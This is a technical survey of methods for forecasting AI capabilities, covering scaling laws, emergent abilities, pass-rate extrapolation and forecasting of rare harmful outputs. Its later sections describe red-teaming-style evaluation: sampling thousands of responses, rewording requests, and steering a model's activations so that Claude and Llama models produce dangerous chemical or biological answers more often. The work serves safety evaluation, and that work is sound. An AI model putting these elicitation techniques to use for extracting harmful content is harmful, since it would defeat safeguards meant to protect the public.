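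Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer as the score. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other options, and fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. A benchmark's average can be steadier than these single-question results, but they suggest that a forecaster would need to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

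A more discouraging result comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, who re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough with loss for a simple formula to fit. On the others, scores fell as models improved, went down and then up, jumped suddenly, wobbled, or showed no trend. The 39% is probably too harsh on the two-step method, because the researchers counted sudden jumps as failures and a sigmoid can sometimes fit those. (Whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring is a separate dispute.)

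The same researchers compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three scaled differently in each. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. So developers can't assume that a task that scaled well in someone else's experiment will also scale well in theirs.

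Changing the training data can also make these predictions inaccurate. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on some tasks. They also found that existing open models with the same average loss could have quite different scores. A developer that changes its data between the small runs and the large one may need to redo the small runs.

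One response is to drop the fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The drawback is that a developer has no simple curve to inspect when the forecast looks odd.

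### Getting more information out of small models

Some benchmarks are hard to predict because their scores fluctuate during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used small models, mostly of about a billion parameters or fewer, to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks. It measured noise as the variation in the large model's score over its last 30 checkpoints. Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65.

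The researchers then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, a form of loss on the text of the correct answer. This reduced the forecast error on 73% of the benchmarks. The relative error fell from 38.6% to 5.9% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 23.6% to 1.0% for a set of short programming tasks, but it rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on a reading test. Using bits per byte makes forecasting easier by changing what the forecaster predicts, so someone who wants to know how many problems the model will solve still has to convert bits per byte into a score.

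Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested whether a model's token predictions on expert-written solutions could be used to forecast its later scores. A small model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the expert's next step when given the earlier ones. The researchers tracked 80 measures of this kind, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its scores on ten tasks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on overall loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

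Their method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tasks, though, and on one it missed by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exact. They also forecast a model's scores from its own early training, which is easier than forecasting a larger model's. In a separate test, they used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 sets of training data for a model with 1 billion. They ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly, using a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking is enough for a developer choosing training data, but not for a safety team that needs to know the score.

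The most promising recent approach gives small models hints. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made easier versions of a benchmark by showing the model part of a solution, or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Small models that score near zero on the original test begin to succeed as the hints grow, and their scores rise smoothly. The researchers fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together. Leaving out the terms for its floor and ceiling, it is

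S = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))),

where H is the amount of help and C is here the logarithm of compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

This curve, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of its true value, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs worked solutions or help from a stronger model, and neither may exist for an ability that no person or model yet has.

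### Reinforcement learning needs its own curve

All these forecasts either concern pretraining or treat finished models of different sizes as one family. They don't predict how much a given model will gain from further reinforcement learning, which can make it much better at solving problems without lowering its pretraining loss. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so a curve that rises without limit will eventually overestimate them.

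Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used the sigmoid

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the success rate on problems that the researchers kept out of training, and R₀ is its starting value. A is now the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness.

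The ceiling matters because a recipe that leads early can fall behind later. For example, suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The second has a ceiling of 65% but takes 8,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 35% to 29% after 2,000 GPU-hours, but trails by 49% to 59% after 50,000.

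Khatri's team found such reversals in practice. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. For their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error of about ±0.02 in the ceiling.

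This accuracy is good, but the team extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did. They predicted the second half of a training run from the first half, with the same model and data, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated to at least 1,000 times as much compute.

The choice of curve can matter even when a forecast covers only a doubling of compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a curve that gains a fixed amount each time compute doubles and never levels off. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves matched the early results almost perfectly. Later, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts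 were reliable for mathematics but not for coding and planning, which seriously limits the use of such curves for forecasting cyberattack capabilities.

Researchers have predicted further ahead in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts for agents in two video games across increases in compute of up to a hundredfold. Elo ratings, which rank players by comparing their results, were much easier to predict than average scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies chess models pretrained on records of human play and then trained with reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss predicted how well they played at the end. If that held for programming or research, developers could forecast both stages of training from small models, but chess, unlike most work, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

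### Planning the runs and recognising a bad fit

The formula L = E + A·C^(−α) has three unknowns, so it can fit three sensible-looking points exactly even if it is the wrong formula. A developer needs more than three points, and can get them by varying the amount of training text as well as the model size, as Bhagia's team did with its 16 runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends a few widely spaced sizes over many similar ones, with most of the runs at the smallest size, where each takes little compute. One run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

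The developer should choose the metric before seeing the large model's results, and can also check beforehand how noisy each task is. Bhagia and colleagues compared how much a 1.3-billion-parameter model's task loss varied over its last ten checkpoints with the error in their forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.82, so a developer can use a small model to identify tasks whose forecasts are likely to be unreliable. Averaging the last few checkpoints can also reduce the error, as it did on 20 of 30 benchmarks in Heineman and colleagues' experiments. If the small models all score at the level of guessing, the developer needs bits per byte, hints or a different test, because the scores contain no trend.

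It should then hold back the largest of the small models, fit the curve to the others and check whether the curve predicts the held-back model's loss. In the invented example, fitting only the runs at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ gives a forecast for 10²² of 2.421 if E is 1.5 and 2.449 if E is 2.1. The actual loss was 2.431. The check can expose a wrong E, but only if repeated runs differ by less than about 0.01. It also covers only one tenfold step, while the real forecast covers two more.

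Developers can often tell that a fit is failing before the large run starts. The curve may run below the data at both ends and above it in the middle, or the reverse, which means it has the wrong shape. The estimate of E may change a lot when the developer removes one run, or two formulas may fit the small models equally well but disagree at the target. For a task score, the warning may be a dip as models grow, or a sigmoid with no data in its upper half. A high R², the usual measure of how closely a curve fits its data, does not make a forecast reliable, since both curves that Cheng and Huang's team compared averaged above 0.99 before they diverged. If the formulas disagree, the developer can publish the whole range of forecasts, and should do so before the large run finishes so that nobody can select the most accurate curve afterwards.

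## Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

Predicting a large model's score from those of small models is easiest when the small models already do a little better than chance. On some tasks, however, every small model fails and then a larger one succeeds. Such a jump can come from the scoring rule, a real change in what the network has learned, luck in a single training run, or a new training method or tool. The warning signs available to a forecaster differ by cause, and sometimes there are none.

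### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argues that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", about how changes in quantity can lead to changes in kind.

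One example is arithmetic, including the addition of three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did clearly better at 13 billion parameters, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did no better than guessing, even with up to about 5 × 10²³ training operations. Google's PaLM beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

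When GPT-3 failed on the Word in Context benchmark, its developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. That explanation proved wrong when PaLM succeeded without the change, mainly because it was larger.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the five stages of making a biological weapon, with tokens in place of stages. If a model independently gets each of L tokens right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, then

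whole-answer accuracy ≈ p^L.

For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer errors but adds 79 points.

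A short test exaggerates the effect. If the model has a 0.5 chance of getting each token right, it answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time. Large gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect. Schaeffer's team had access to four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a gradual rise between those two would have looked like a jump.

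The team tested these models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scores jumped when the team counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on perfect answers. The team also deliberately produced a jump in small image classifiers. These classifiers improved steadily on single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when success required classifying every image in a set correctly.

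This is convincing for arithmetic. The team also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, using Wei's list of emergent abilities. More than 92% of the abilities on that list appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often evaluators used those two rules overall.

If the scoring rule is the cause, a forecaster could have seen progress in the probabilities that small models gave to the right answers. Wei and colleagues had checked this on six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would rise. Forecasting that scale requires the two-step method. As an invented example, suppose four models each use ten times the compute of the one before, and their loss per token on ten-token answers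 starts at 0.8 and halves each time. The chance of a perfect answer is e^(−10 × loss), which rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, then 14%, then 37%. A forecaster with only the first two models could have extrapolated the loss to the fourth and used the formula to predict the 37%.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the conversion less reliable. Suppose a model gets 99% of tokens right on half the questions and 60% on the rest. Applying the formula to its average of 79.5% gives a prediction that it will answer 10% of the questions perfectly, but it will actually answer about 45% perfectly, nearly all of them easy ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately before calling a jump real. It also recommends varying the prompts and removing any worked examples from them.

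### What the metric argument leaves open

People usually need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. So users can see an ability arrive quickly even if the model's accuracy per token has been rising for years. The argument by Schaeffer and colleagues is mainly about whether anyone could have predicted the jump. They accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

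A smooth metric helps with forecasting only if someone finds it before the ability appears. Researchers who already know that a model has gained an ability can try different metrics until one gives a smooth curve, but a forecaster has to choose the metric beforehand. This is harder for an ability such as hacking, where many different sequences of actions could succeed and there is no single correct answer to compare with the model's.

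A metric can also improve smoothly without the model learning any answers. When Schaeffer's team rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, while one that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports Brier scores that improved in this way while the models were still no better than guessing.

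### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

Du's team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' pretraining loss with their scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in both languages. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

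The probability that the models gave to the right answer on the two exams also stayed flat above the same threshold, so the jump didn't come from scoring answers only as right or wrong.

Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Du's team therefore proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss don't. This handles cases that a definition based on size can't. For example, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

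Once one model has crossed a threshold, a developer can estimate when others trained on the same data will cross it, but the estimate may be very rough. In the invented loss curve from the previous section, the irreducible loss E was 1.8, and the loss reaches 2.2 at just under 10²⁴ operations. A developer who had assumed an E of 1.5 would have forecast 5 × 10²³ operations, and one who had assumed 2.1 would have forecast 1.7 × 10²⁵, about 33 times as many.

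Du's threshold also doesn't carry over to other developers' models. Loss depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so 2.2 isn't comparable to the loss of 0.76 in OpenAI's account of its models' mathematics. Measuring every model on the same text doesn't fully solve this. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. This ranking's correlation with the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks averaged only 0.36, compared with 0.81 for a combination of the researchers' token measures.

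The greatest difficulty is finding a threshold before any model has crossed it. Du's team trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four tests, so their scores gave no sign of the threshold at a loss of 2.2. There may be similar thresholds below the lowest loss any developer has reached, and the same method couldn't reveal them.

### Sudden changes inside the network

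Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns in sudden steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found many abrupt changes that disappeared when researchers averaged the loss over all the data. The more of these changes there are, and the more their timing differs, the smoother the average looks.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which are public and have many checkpoints saved during training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

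At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens the task required. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that these patterns were what the model had been missing. The researchers found much the same on three other simple tasks, but nobody knows whether complex abilities such as hacking emerge this way.

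*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why small models miss some abilities altogether. The researchers inserted two artificial tasks into the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and varied how often the tasks appeared. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rarer. The small models learned a little from each example, then lost it as they trained on the more common material. That material interfered less in the larger models, so they could build on what they had learned.

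A developer might therefore make an ability appear earlier by adding more examples of it to the training data, without making the model larger. A forecaster inside the company could watch for this change, but outsiders usually can't see it.

Researchers can sometimes predict that an ability will appear by monitoring a model's internal components. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe trained 30 very small models on an artificial language and tracked when they learned to copy repeated patterns. Copying first requires an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. The best possible threshold on training loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of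 a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a new language.

The rule can also raise false alarms. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, then trained ten models in a way that prevented them from learning to copy. The rule predicted that all ten would learn to copy. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms, and in the runs that did learn to copy, the combined rule gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. But using such a rule requires knowing which mechanism to look for, and nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is an open problem to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

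### Different results from the same recipe

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, which hides the role of chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines things such as the initial weights. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

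Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of training runs succeed at a small model size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large one. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing what looks like a clean jump, which is equally likely to appear at the medium or large size. The developer also has a 20% chance of seeing a model succeed and a larger one fail.

Zhao's team also tried this with a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset two of its final components to random values 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. The copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because its copies didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would score. With 1.5 billion parameters, the copies consistently scored around 25% or above. The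 split at the smaller size remained when the researchers measured loss, so it wasn't just an effect of the scoring rule. But it mostly reflected whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format, and resetting part of a model is not the same as training it from scratch.

Chance explains only part of the results in these experiments. In the addition task, some models with three layers succeeded, but none with fewer did. The ability therefore required a minimum size, though one well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

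A forecaster who trained several small models could have seen the first successes early. If 20% of runs succeed, a single run will fail to show the ability 80% of the time, while 14 runs have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers can afford that many runs with small models but not with their largest ones. For those, they can forecast only the probability that the ability will appear.

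Baherwani and colleagues confirmed the main result on the Pythia models, which their developers had trained from scratch on ordinary text. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated sequence, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The study also found that chance affects when a model gains an ability, though larger models gain it earlier on average. A model that fails a test halfway through training may therefore pass later in the same run.

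### New methods and tools

Smaller models can later gain an ability that first appeared only in larger ones. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon made it work with 11 billion.

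Testing a method on small models doesn't always show how well it will work on large ones. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, didn't beat ordinary prompting until models reached around 100 billion parameters. A researcher who tested it on models a tenth of that size would have concluded that it didn't work. By contrast, fine-tuning models to write out their working for eight-digit addition helped at just 40 million parameters.

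Reinforcement learning has since become another way for abilities to appear without a larger model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) separately discusses models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and links this training to a shift from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy.

Some of the jumps that seemed separate may have had a common cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the argument that many language abilities are by-products of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Most of the tests Wei's team collected included such examples. If the argument is right, forecasters could have tracked in-context learning instead of dozens of separate tasks.

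Curves fitted to results from older training and prompting methods can't show how much a new method will improve performance. But forecasters can often read about a method before developers apply it to their largest models, and evaluators can retest the strongest existing model as soon as the method is public. For unpublished methods, the warning threshold needs a margin, such as the factor g introduced earlier. Evaluators can base the margin on how much past methods helped, though the next one may help more.

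## Detecting an ability while it is still weak or rare

A score of zero doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. The model may succeed once in a thousand attempts, or need only a little training on the task. The parts of the network that the ability depends on may also have started to form. Evaluators can look for each of these signs before an ordinary test detects the ability.

### How much a run of failures rules out

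If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be about 3%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Some of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests allow 100 million tokens per attempt, so 3,000 attempts could take up to 300 billion tokens.

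If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts.

This formula applies to a single task. On a set of tasks, the average success rate isn't enough to predict how many a model will solve with repeated attempts, because difficulty varies. Suppose the average is 1%. If every task has exactly that rate, a model allowed 100 attempts at each will solve 63% of them. If the rates instead follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 1 and 99, the average is still 1%, but the model will solve only 50%. With 1,000 attempts at each task, it will solve nearly 100% in the first case and 91% in the second.

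The usual way to forecast success over many attempts is to extend a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which can mislead because the trend over the first few attempts may not last. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, instead start by estimating how much difficulty varies across problems. They fit a beta distribution to the successes and failures on each problem, and give more attempts to the problems that look hardest. With 10,000 attempts shared across a whole benchmark, their forecasts came much closer than those of older methods to results based on 10,000 attempts per problem. Their method assumes that the chance of success stays the same on every attempt, so it would underestimate an agent that learns from its mistakes.

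### Recovering a curve from tiny pass rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used repeated sampling to forecast a larger model's scores. A small model attempts each problem until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. The researchers then fit

pass rate = e^(−cN^(−α)),

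where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores has the same shape, with compute in place of model size.

The formula implies that −log(pass rate) shrinks by the same factor each time the model grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.6.

| Relative model size | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate | Chance of no success in 100 attempts |
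|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8.3% | 0.02% |

The two smallest models would probably score zero on an ordinary test, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. An evaluator who made enough attempts could measure both models' pass rates and use them to predict those of the two larger models. This method keeps the original standard of success, unlike the smoother metrics proposed in the dispute over emergence.

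Hu's team trained two series of models on different data. In each series, they used the six smaller models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the pass rate of the largest, which had 2.4 billion. For one series, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% on the HumanEval programming problems, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Such a close match was probably partly luck, since the same method was off by 3% of the true value on HumanEval in the other series. It was off by 2% on questions about dates and by 19% on identifying films from emoji. The largest model also used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next largest, so this was a short extrapolation.

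Fitting a separate curve to each problem improved predictions on HumanEval, where a single curve for the whole test was off by 9% and 21%. As the models grew from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on one easy problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On a harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8%. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers estimated the pass rate from the models' loss on the reference answer.

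On five of eight tasks in which models had to follow unusual patterns, performance improved faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. The team suggests that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the faster-improving one eventually takes over. They fitted this explanation to the data afterwards and did not use it to make a forecast.

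Lucky guesses also distort very low pass rates. The team removed nine of the 50 film questions because the titles were common words that even a weak model might produce by chance. On a multiple-choice test, guessing can hide a small improvement.

### Fine-tuning as a preview of a stronger model

Fine-tuning can give an earlier signal on tasks like these. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that an ability appears in weaker models if they are first trained on examples of the task, and in weaker models still if they are given more examples. Evaluators also use fine-tuning to reveal what a model can already do, but here the aim is to predict when later models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

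The researchers take several checkpoints of a small model that can't yet do the task and fine-tune each on different amounts of data. They then fit

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss below which the score starts to rise, and the other letters are fitted constants. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for an untuned model.

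Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.1 after 1,000 and at 2.0 after 100. Each tenfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.1. A model given ten examples in its prompt should then gain the ability at a loss of about 1.9.

Snell's team tested this with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method could work.

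| Task | Error in predicted loss, all checkpoints | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.003 | 1.9 |

If developers' training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, 4.3 times the compute corresponds to about 11 months' notice, and 1.9 times to just under five months. The fine-tuning would use up some of that time.

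The team counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is fairly generous, since by their own estimate, increasing Llama 2 from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters would lower its loss by only about 0.15. The forecasts can also fail abruptly. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out just the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985.

They also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because no larger model trained on the same data existed.

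This is much less notice than OpenAI had when it predicted GPT-4's programming scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI's small models could already solve some of the problems it was forecasting, whereas Snell's models had barely begun to solve theirs.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A behaviour can also be rare because few inputs bring it out. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts what the same model will do when it receives many more queries.

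For each test query, they first estimate the probability p that the model will show the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer. They turn this into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and fit the line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions come close to this shape. Finally, they extend the line to S = 1/n to estimate the score of the riskiest of n queries.

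For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. If each query were sent once, the developer would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Extending the line through these two points gives a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

Jones's team tested the method on several Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. From at most 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by a lot. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72%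 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can phrase the same information in many ways. In a smaller test that accepted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The method depends heavily on the test queries resembling real ones. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, but 100,000 real queries will contain about five. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail badly on real user prompts. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all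 eleven models they tested.

They fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was about threefold. A developer would have to release the fine-tuned model, since the better forecast doesn't apply to the original.

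Estimating p by sampling is slow when p is tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, speed it up with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change by giving each answer a weight of

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.

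If an answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one, its weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.0005. About 200 of 1,000 samples from the altered model will contain the answer, and 200 × 0.0005 ÷ 1,000 recovers the original probability of 0.0001. In one set of experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method would be harder to apply to a task that a model can barely do, because making the model more willing to attempt the task may not improve its ability to do it.

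The same researchers show that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. An ordinary rewording of one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. Test queries therefore need to include the different ways people might ask for the same thing.

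### Signs inside the network

A developer can also monitor a model's internal components during training, as Howe did with the attention head that forms before a model learns to copy. In the 30 small models, this gave advance warning equal to about 15% of the training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports a rank correlation of 0.977 across these models between when the head appeared and when the ability appeared. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order in which the runs gained the head exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability.

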